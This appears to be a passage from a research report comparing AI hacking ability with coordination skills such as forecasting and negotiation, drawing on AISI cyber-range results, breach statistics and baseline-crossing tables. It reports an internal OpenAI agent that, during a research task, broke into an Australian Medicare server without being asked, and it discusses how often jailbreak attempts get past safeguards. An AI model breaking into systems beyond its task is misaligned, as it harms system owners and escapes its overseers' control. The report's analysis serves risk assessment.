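The suite cannot settle that question because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. METR's software tasks had the same problem. Six long tasks are also a small sample. A model that could solve 61 percent of such tasks would still have a 5 percent chance of solving all six chosen at random.

AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold partly because, without the limit, recent models succeed so often that their horizons can't be calculated. The published horizons therefore understate what an attacker using more tokens could achieve with the same models.

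The ExploitBench test also became saturated. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from later in 2026, scored 100 percent on it, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39 percent on a version rebuilt with security flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder.

The security company Irregular still has tests with room at the top. Its FrontierCyber suite asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

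| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. The difficulty labels may therefore not match how hard the challenges are for models, though neither model solved the elite challenges. On another Irregular test, which requires carrying out an attack from planning to completion, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent.

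### The first complete attacks

AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attacker's goal as getting sensitive data out of a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Reliability matters more here than on short tasks. A model with an independent 96 percent chance of success at each of 32 steps would finish the range 27 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it would finish 52 percent of the time. In practice, some steps are harder than others and a model can retry after a failure, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability can make complete attacks much more common.

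Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April 2026. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model, which was the first to finish a second range, Cooling Tower. That range simulates an attack on the technology that controls physical equipment. The table also includes results for Zero Energy, a harder range from late 2026.

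| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

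Chance could easily explain the difference between three and six completions of The Last Ones in ten attempts each (p = 0.37). The newer checkpoint's completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that it was stronger. The earlier version failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

These two ranges are easier than most real targets. Their designers built in weaknesses that lead to the goal, and the model starts with access to the network. Nobody responds to the attack, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access.

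Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the earlier trend in tests by AISI, which sells neither model, and this is evidence of a real jump in ability. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start an initiative worth over $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics, whose case Epoch AI describes, doubted that Mythos Preview was a major advance, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and its launch was not followed by a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about GPT-5.5's ability, because safeguards restrict what users can do with it and a serious attack takes time to prepare.

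### Scaffolds and open models

*Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap scaffold, which is software built around a model, then closed the gap between Mythos and weaker models. A government that watched only the highest-ranked model could therefore miss a threat from a weaker one with better software.

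Attackers can also download open models and run them where the developer can't monitor them. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated network range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges.

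If the delay stayed the same, an open model would have matched the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results cannot predict this, because open models might not repeat such a large jump. Even the longest of these delays is short compared with the years an international agreement can take.

Open models also cost less to run. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made less progress.

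### Zero Energy

In April, AISI predicted that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. It spent five months building Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, reviewed its design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and the designers did not plant an attack route for the models to find.

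The two Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A technical fault cut short another run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that it might have with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run. The five months that some coverage compared it with is how long people spent building the range, not attacking it, so the comparison does not show how the model performs relative to human attackers.

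AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the network, test them and build their own tools, instead of only applying known techniques. It had not seen this on its earlier ranges. This behavior matters more than the number of successes, because defenders can prepare for known techniques. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which shows that it could reliably solve this network, but the result covers only one network.

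### Conditions that limit the result

A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the network, which made the test easier than AISI intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started like an attacker who was already inside. The result is therefore better evidence about taking over a network from within than about breaking into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

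Automated security software was running, but no security staff watched for or responded to the attack. A typical run by the faster model lasted more than 15 hours, which might have given a good team time to notice and intervene. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits of the test. Some built-in Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

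AISI had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. On OpenAI's own tests, Astra refuses 91.5 percent of hacking requests that try to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But completing an attack takes much more than one answered request. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

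Other conditions may have made the test harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access and nobody to guide them, and a better scaffold or a larger budget might have improved their results. AISI therefore describes its findings as a lower limit on what the models can do. It did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker, which would require an uplift study like those in biology.

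### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its highest danger level for hacking, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, important real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". In August 2026 it said it could not rule out Critical for the forthcoming Astra model.

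By 17 November, OpenAI had gone further, stating in its published safety report that both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, met the threshold. This is a stronger statement than the precautionary biology ratings of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security specialists.

AISI says its results support the rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second route to the rating, since the models had only a general goal and found their own way through a hardened network. Whether it fully meets that criterion depends on what counts as a hardened target. If a hardened target must have a security team, the models would still need to succeed against a target that has one.

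### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which tells all organisations that progress in AI has changed their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises its advice to IT staff, which is to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

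The NCSC had been more restrained in its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which considers AI unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to operate on a larger scale. A week before the Zero Energy results, the agency had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, none of which exploited new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

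Faster updates defend well against attacks of that kind. They would help less against a model that can find new flaws itself, because software makers cannot fix flaws they do not know about. Keeping systems off the internet helps in both cases, but it would not stop an attacker who is already inside the network, which is roughly where the models started in Zero Energy.

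## Records of real-world use

By late 2026, public records of harm involving AI included a surge in reported data breaches and an AI agent's break-in at an Australian government website. Most records of AI use for coordination are traders' accounts of their profits and companies' accounts of bargaining with suppliers. These records show that people already use AI both to cause harm and to coordinate, but few include a comparison group that would show how much difference AI made.

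### Bargaining with suppliers

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, about 20 percent of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring more buyers would have cost more than better terms were worth. Walmart gave some of these negotiations to a chatbot from Pactum AI. Its buyers chose the suppliers and wrote practice scenarios, which became structured scripts for the conversations. The chatbot could ask for a discount and offer a supplier the chance to sell more in return.

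Walmart's international division invited about 100 small suppliers to a pilot of a negotiation bot, and 89 took part. The bot reached a deal with 64 percent of them, against a target of 20 percent, and negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5 percent on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

The pilot had a target but no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the bot bargained better than a person would have. For many of these suppliers, the realistic alternative was no negotiation, so the bot probably produced much of the saving. However, the figures measure only Walmart's gains. Later payment is a cost to the supplier, so the deals may have moved money to Walmart without increasing the joint surplus.

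Other companies keep people more closely involved. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that a human expert approves the final agreement when the shipping company Maersk uses AI to negotiate. It also reports that Maersk got better prices after its AI had bargained with the same supplier for more rounds, although market prices may also have changed between rounds. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom used partly automated systems for maintenance and operations contracts, and Vodafone reportedly saved a significant amount. Walmart, by contrast, lets its system settle restocking terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval.

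In June 2026, MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* stated that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents for supplier deals at scale. This is good evidence of adoption but weaker evidence of benefit, although companies would probably stop using a system that clearly lost them money.

### Disputes and diplomacy

Mediation is harder to study in the field because it is usually confidential. When an AI tool assists a trained mediator, researchers also cannot tell from a settlement how much the AI contributed. An online shop can count the complaints its system closes, but that count includes complaints from customers who gave up. Courts could run a fairer comparison because they already record which cases settle and which come back. A court could offer AI help in a random half of its small claims and compare the two halves a year later.

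The American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator since November 2025 for construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews each decision. In peacebuilding, the 2024 dialogue between Israelis and Palestinians is a rare published case from a real conflict. Its organisers measured support for joint statements but did not measure any effect on the war.

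Foreign ministries have strong reasons to keep quiet about their use of AI. A government that admitted using a model to decide the minimum terms it would accept in a negotiation would give rivals a reason to study or manipulate that model. Officials also might not know if a forecast helped them avoid a crisis.

### Forecasts with money at stake

Prediction markets compare traders with one another, since a trader profits only by being more accurate than the prices other people set. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from summer 2026, Alexander reports meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. The company FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25 percent with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell.

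Luck is a poor explanation for the first result, if the founder's account is accurate. When prices are fair and a trader has no special skill, the trader's expected wealth stays equal to the original stake. The chance of multiplying that stake by K is therefore at most 1/K, whatever the betting strategy. Here K is about 57,000, so tens of thousands of unskilled traders would have to take extreme risks before one such success became likely. For FutureSearch's gain of 25 percent, the limit is 1/1.25, or 80 percent, so that result is little evidence of skill without details of how long the company traded and how much risk it took.

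Profits also reflect speed, because an AI system can check hundreds of markets a week and find errors too small to be worth a person's time. The founder did not expect to repeat the gain, because the AI had already made the easiest profits on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. If good forecasting bots spread, each one's profits will probably fall as market prices become more accurate, so falling profits would then be a sign of progress.

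### AI-assisted attacks in Britain

On 3 November 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were finding far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) announced the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

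Both statements may be right. The earlier one was about the large number of newly found flaws, while the later one described attacks that used old weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys. Victims also need time to discover and report an attack.

The NCSC based its statement on incidents that organisations in several sectors had reported. Martin describes attackers combining software built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC named Artex as the main tool. Artex was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

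The NCSC described the rise without giving a number, so nobody can calculate how fast these attacks are growing. The tools are also easy to detect. Attacks with stealthier tools are more likely to be missing from the agency's evidence, so if attackers switch to such tools, reports could fall while attacks increase.

### Japan's breach reports

Japan has breach figures because its Personal Information Protection Commission requires companies to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September. The daily rate therefore rose about fivefold, from 10 to 52. The commission received 1,256 reports in the whole of the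 previous fiscal year.

A rise this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the number of reports can grow much faster than the number of attacks. When someone breaks into a cloud provider, many of its customers may each have a breach to report. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes how an attack on 13 November on a service run by the company Plaid led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more than the 2,094 reports the commission received between April and mid-October.

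A private survey by the MM Research Institute counted 237 breaches in November, far fewer than the commission's figure for half of October. The survey probably counts cases differently, so the gap is not good evidence that attacks declined. The commission's count leaves out financial and telecommunications companies.

Neither count shows what role AI played. Nippon.com says many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools, which fits the NCSC's account of the same months. But the commission did not count AI-assisted breaches separately, and nobody has published the share of the 830 in which investigators found signs of AI.

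### The Medicare portal breach

In the Australian case, AI's role is certain because the developer confirmed it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government correspondence. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

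The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through a public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept its access.

The break-in took months to reach the government:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
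| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other national bodies have been informed | 92 |

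OpenAI found the incident by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. Services Australia seems to have learned of it only from the email, so without that review the breach might have stayed unknown. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for both the unauthorised access and how it had responded.

This incident shows that an agent can break into a real government system while doing an ordinary research task, without anyone asking it to attack. One incident cannot show how often agents do this. Because OpenAI was training and evaluating its models at the time, the incident also shows that a test can itself cause harm.

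### Why the records are uneven

Suppose 1,000 attacks use AI in a month. If victims notice half of them and report 40 percent of those, and investigators identify AI in 10 percent of the reports, the public record contains 20 AI-assisted attacks. If investigators later identify AI in 20 percent of the reports, the record contains 40, even though the number of attacks has not changed.

The use of AI in attacks is difficult to recognise. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a case in which the company could examine the attackers' AI software only because they had left it on a device. Because security logs often contain no sign of AI, Sophos believes there are more AI-assisted attacks than any security company can prove. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, but its point about logs is sound. People can also overcount AI-assisted attacks if they blame AI for any sudden rise in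 attacks.

Developers have better evidence about their own users. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. It found them through automated monitoring and investigations, so better monitoring would raise the number even if misuse stayed constant. The count also excludes people who run open models on their own computers.

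The records of coordination have gaps of a different kind:

| Event | What usually creates a public record | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data breach at a company | A legal duty to report it | Whether the attacker used AI |
| Break-in by a developer's own agent | The developer's search of its logs | Incidents the search missed |
| Deal made by a purchasing bot | A case study by the buyer or vendor | Failed pilots and the supplier's gains |
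| Profit made by a trading bot | The owner's own account | Bots that lost money |
| Dispute settled with AI help | The parties' consent to publish | How the case would have ended without AI |
| Crisis avoided | Usually nothing | The crisis itself |

Selective publication can make a useless product look effective. Suppose 20 companies try a bot that has no effect on prices, and each company's estimate of its savings has a typical random error of one percentage point. On average, the luckiest of the 20 would appear to save about 1.9 percent. If only that company published its result, readers would see a larger saving than Walmart's 1.5 percent.

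Counting published cases would therefore overstate how common harmful uses are relative to coordination. The published coordination cases would also look more successful than the typical one. These biases do not cancel out, because the first affects the number of cases and the second affects how successful the coordination cases appear.

Cases of biological misuse are even harder to count. MI5's public warning in October 2026 was about how AI could change the threat from biological weapons, not a finding that someone had used AI to build one. Police and intelligence services may keep a foiled plot secret, and may never learn whether the plotter consulted a model. A lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried.

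### From ability to effect

Real-world effects do not always require the strongest models. The British attacks relied on known weaknesses and cheap models, and Walmart's bot followed scripts. Both succeeded largely because software made it affordable to repeat simple work many more times. High scores on difficult tests of a skill may therefore come well after its first practical effects, or well before its most serious ones.

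People may be slow to use even an accurate system if they don't trust it. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with monitoring of data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1 percent and its rival Preseen's gave 2.2 percent. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, did not accept the forecasts. He reasoned that the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate. His objection is fair, but it also applies to many of the unusual decisions for which governments most need help.

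Attackers depend less on other people's trust, but they have to get past defences. The British government's DROMOS project tested AI on government networks and found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. The government has also allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they control the systems under attack and can change them. However, David Chismon, its technology chief for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough.

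Defenders also have to install the fixes that AI helps them find. Sophos reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, which controls mobile devices' access to company systems, within 24 hours after code showing how to do it was published. An organisation that updates its systems once a month would have been exposed for weeks.

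## When each ability passed a human baseline

A baseline crossing is the date when an AI system first equals or passes a given group of people on the same test. These dates allow very different abilities to be compared, but whether coordination skills or dangerous capabilities come first depends on which people the testers chose. AI passed biologists with doctorates on written questions in 2024, while no public trial appears to have compared it with professional mediators yet.

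### The crossing table

The first date for each crossing below is when the model came out or took the test, and the date in brackets is when researchers published the result. "Not tested" means no public comparison with that group seems to exist. "Implied" means AI has passed a more skilled group on similar work.

| Ability | Novice | Trained person | Professional | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
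| Forecasting | By February 2025 (October 2025) | Implied | Summer 2026 (December 2026) | Level in spring 2026 (September 2026) |
| Negotiation | 2022 (November 2022), one board game | By August 2025 (2026) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mediation | Undated system (2024), drafting only | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Strategic judgement | Not tested | Not tested | Policy: not tested. AI experiments: 2026 (2026). Office work: not crossed | Not tested |
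| Biology, written questions | Implied | Implied | Early 2024 (December 2025) | Not tested |
| Hacking, short tasks | Implied | 2025 (December 2025) | April 2026 (April 2026) | Not tested |
| Autonomous action, software | Implied | Implied | Checkable tasks: by November 2026 (November 2026). Judgement tasks: not crossed | Not tested |

Some of these dates depend on the threshold chosen for passing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) labels its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need, but doesn't give a human success rate to compare with the model's. The table therefore counts a level as passed once a model solves at least half of the tasks at that level. Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert tasks in April 2026, which would not have passed with a threshold of 75 percent.

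The biology row covers only written questions. Laboratory trials compare novices who have AI with novices who do not, so they do not measure the model itself against people. The professionals in the software row were new to the projects they worked on.

The order is reversed in the forecasting row, where AI matched a team of professionals before it passed the typical professional. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the bot and Pro teams were statistically level, but the best bot still trailed nine of the ten Pros. It averaged 20.5 points on a score that compares each forecaster with the others, while the Pros averaged between 18.6 and 25.3. By summer, according to Wilson, the best bot trailed only four Pros. Luck probably helped it, since it was the best of 274 bots, and Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous.

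### Model dates and publication dates

A result can be reported long after the model that achieved it appeared. AISI publicly reported that a model had passed the human baseline in biology almost two years after that model appeared. The delay was eight months for forecasting against the public. Wilson published the analysis of Metaculus's spring tournament on 2 September 2026, 140 days after the tournament closed on 15 April. But AISI reported Mythos Preview's hacking results in the month the model appeared.

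ForecastBench does not rank a system until 50 days after its first forecast. The leading entry from Cassi AI, which Dominus lists under the date 10 May 2026, therefore could not have reached the main leaderboard before the end of June.

Ordering these results by publication date would put AI's lead over the public at forecasting two months before its lead over biology experts, even though the biology model was about a year older. Model dates are a better guide to when an ability existed, while publication dates better show when outsiders could have known about it. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 4.7-fold during an eight-month publication delay, so a government that relies on published results may be preparing for much weaker models than those already in use.

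### Why the raw rates cannot be compared

AISI first estimated a doubling time of eight months for hacking, then 4.7 months, which correspond to growth by factors of about 2.8 and 5.9 a year. Kinniment and colleagues estimated 3.6 months for software, or a factor of about 10 a year. These rates at least share a unit, the time a skilled human needs to complete a task.

Forecasting has no such unit. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, with a preview of Grok 4.20 that made its forecasts a year later. The difficulty-adjusted Brier score fell from 0.117 to 0.102, a 13 percent reduction in error that looks tiny beside tenfold growth.

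But forecasting error cannot fall to zero. If an event has a true chance q and a forecaster gives it probability p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the second part reflects the forecaster's mistakes. The first part remains even when p equals q, so if every question had a true chance of 10 percent, a perfect forecaster would still score 0.09. Progress should be measured by the error above this floor, but nobody knows exactly where the floor is. The table shows the same improvement under three assumptions about the floor, treating the adjusted scores as ordinary Brier scores.

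| Assumed floor | Avoidable error, October 2024 | Avoidable error, October 2025 | Time to halve at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.117 | 0.102 | 5.1 years |
| 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.052 | 2.7 years |
| 0.08 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 1.3 years |

The floor is probably not much higher than 0.085, the superforecasters' score at the time. If it is close to that, forecasting improved quickly and has little room left to improve. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes the AI researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who take roughly this view. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already near the limit. If they are right, AI forecasting scores will level off at about the human level. A reader comparing them with rising hacking scores might conclude that coordination had stalled, when forecasting had almost reached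 its limit.

A straight-line projection still predicted fairly well when AI would match the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues expected this to happen in June 2026 on dataset questions and in August on market questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both happened about a month earlier than projected. Bastani and colleagues also projected overall parity in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027. This date is odd because it is later than the dates for both question types, even though the overall score is their average. One possible reason is that different models led on each type, so no single model matched the superforecasters on both.

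### Months from one rung to the next

Abilities measured in different units can be compared by how long AI took to go from matching one group of people to matching a better one. In forecasting, GPT-4.5 had passed the public's median by February 2025, and Cassi's entry matched the superforecasters' median in May 2026. That took at least 15 months, because an earlier model may already have passed the public. In hacking, models completed half of the apprentice tasks at some point in 2025 and most of the expert tasks in April 2026, about six to 15 months later. AI may have progressed faster in hacking, but these intervals are too imprecise to be sure. AISI also allowed models 20 times as much text on the expert tasks, which would have helped them reach that level sooner.

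Using this scale means assuming that the gaps between levels are the same size in every field, which is doubtful. AISI's expert tasks typically require at least ten years of experience, and its apprentice tasks require far less. Superforecasters are people with a record of accuracy, and some may have needed little training to achieve it. Using the scale also means assuming that human performance stays constant, but Metaculus thought its Pros had become better at working together during 2025.

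The larger difficulty is that measuring an interval requires two crossings of a human baseline on similar tests. Negotiation has two crossings, a board game in 2022 and business exercises in 2025, but they test different skills against different people. Mediation has only one. The method therefore cannot measure speed for half of the coordination skills, even before strategic judgement is considered.

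### Time horizons across domains

In principle, researchers could measure a time horizon for any kind of work that people can be timed doing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tried this with nine existing benchmarks. For each, the researchers collected or estimated how long people take on the tasks, then found the horizon that best fit the models' published scores. Where only an overall score was available, they assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as in METR's own software tests. This can produce large errors when a model's horizon is far from the typical task length.

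In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the leading models of early 2025 had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and horizons in these domains were doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

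When two domains grow at the same rate, a ratio between their horizons becomes a delay:

delay = log₂(ratio of the horizons) × doubling time

A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months per doubling, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. If negotiation had a horizon 50 times shorter than hacking and grew as fast, it would also be about two years behind. But METR did not test negotiation or mediation. Its ideas for further work included benchmarks on software vulnerabilities and laboratory protocols, both of which concern dangerous capabilities.

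Comparisons also need a common success rate. AISI's 16-minute hacking horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is for 80 percent success, whereas METR's headline figures are for 50 percent. In METR's software tests, the odds of failure typically rose about 1.8-fold each time task length doubled. If hacking follows the same curve, 16 minutes at 80 percent corresponds to about 80 minutes at 50 percent, so comparing the published figures directly would understate the hacking horizon about fivefold.

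The method assumes that work which takes people longer is harder for AI. METR dropped a benchmark from its main analysis if, for most models, the odds of failure rose by less than 28 percent with each doubling of task length. Video questions fell below this threshold. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions correctly about clips shorter than two minutes and 67 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of its skill. METR suspects that a question about a long video needs no more steps of reasoning than one about a short clip. Pay was also a poor predictor of difficulty, since one model's success on freelance programming jobs did not depend significantly on their price.

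The time a person needs may well be a poor measure of difficulty for coordination tasks too. A close election is no harder to forecast when the forecaster spends a week on it instead of an hour. A dispute may take two days to settle because the parties are angry or slow to reply, and a shorter one may need more skill. METR (2026) also notes that its tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a person, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. Time horizons are therefore more suitable for comparing hacking with software work than for comparing either with mediation.

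METR's software estimates are imprecise. In January 2026 it gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. One of the method's main authors said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes 3.6 months to grow from 3.5 to 6.5 hours, so a lead of a few months on this scale could be measurement error.

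### Position on a general capability index

A general capability index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. A researcher could ask how high a model had to score on this index to pass a human baseline, instead of when AI passed it. If a low-scoring model passed the baseline for an ability, that ability is easy for AI relative to people, regardless of the year the model passed it.

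The index helps because the pace of AI progress varies. A METR study, summarised in the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), suggests that Anthropic's models advanced about twice as fast on an index called the ECI after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and that date. The 15 months between the two forecasting crossings include eight months at the old pace and seven at double that pace, so they equal about 22 months of the earlier progress. METR's range for the speed-up, 1.3 to three times, gives 17 to 29 months. The conversion applies Anthropic's pace to every company, although Cassi's system combines several models.

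Because newer models usually score higher, the index mostly changes the spacing of the crossings, not their order. The exceptions are systems built for one skill. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine used a small, dated language model to beat amateur mediators at drafting, so mediation would look like one of the easiest abilities on the index. Using the index assumes that general ability determines when a model passes a baseline, so it works badly where the result depended on scaffolds or training on a single task.

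### How the verdict changes with the baseline

None of these scales removes the need to choose which people to compare AI with. The table below pairs some defensible choices.

| Coordination baseline | Dangerous-capability baseline | Which AI passed first |
|---|---|---|
| Online Diplomacy players (2022) | Experts on biology questions (early 2024) | Coordination |
| The public's median forecast (by February 2025) | Apprentice hacking tasks (2025) | Too close to call |
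| The superforecasters' median (May 2026) | Experts on biology questions (early 2024) | Dangerous capability |
| The superforecasters' median (May 2026) | Expert hacking tasks (April 2026) | Too close to call |
| Professional mediators (not tested) | Expert hacking tasks (April 2026) | Unknown |
| The superforecasters' median (May 2026) | The best human hacking team (not tested) | Unknown |

The last two rows don't show whether coordination or dangerous capabilities passed the human baseline first, because each row is missing a test. Reading "not tested" as "not passed" would put dangerous capabilities ahead in one row and coordination ahead in the other, without evidence for either.

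The professional column of the crossing table offers the fairest comparison because it has dates for both coordination skills and dangerous capabilities. AI passed professionals in written biology more than two years before it passed them in forecasting. It passed them in hacking only a few months before forecasting. Software tasks may have come last, though METR's date for them is only the latest possible one. Overall, dangerous capabilities are ahead in this column, mainly because of the early result in written biology. The column has no results for negotiation or mediation, the two skills closest to making agreements.

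Even biology's lead depends on the kind of work. The largest trial of whether AI can turn beginners into competent laboratory workers found no significant effect with the models of mid-2025, and no later trial has shown that the 2026 models can do it. By that test, forecasting would be ahead of biology. But forecasting's position depends just as much on the choice of baseline. In Dominus's comparison, which uses market prices instead of the superforecasters, AI has not clearly passed the best human forecasts.

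A claim that either coordination skills or dangerous capabilities are ahead should therefore name the task, the people the model was compared with, and the model's date. There is good evidence from written questions that AI beat experts at biology before it beat them at forecasting. Most of the data needed to check the much broader claim that dangerous capabilities came first is missing.

### One success or everyone's consent

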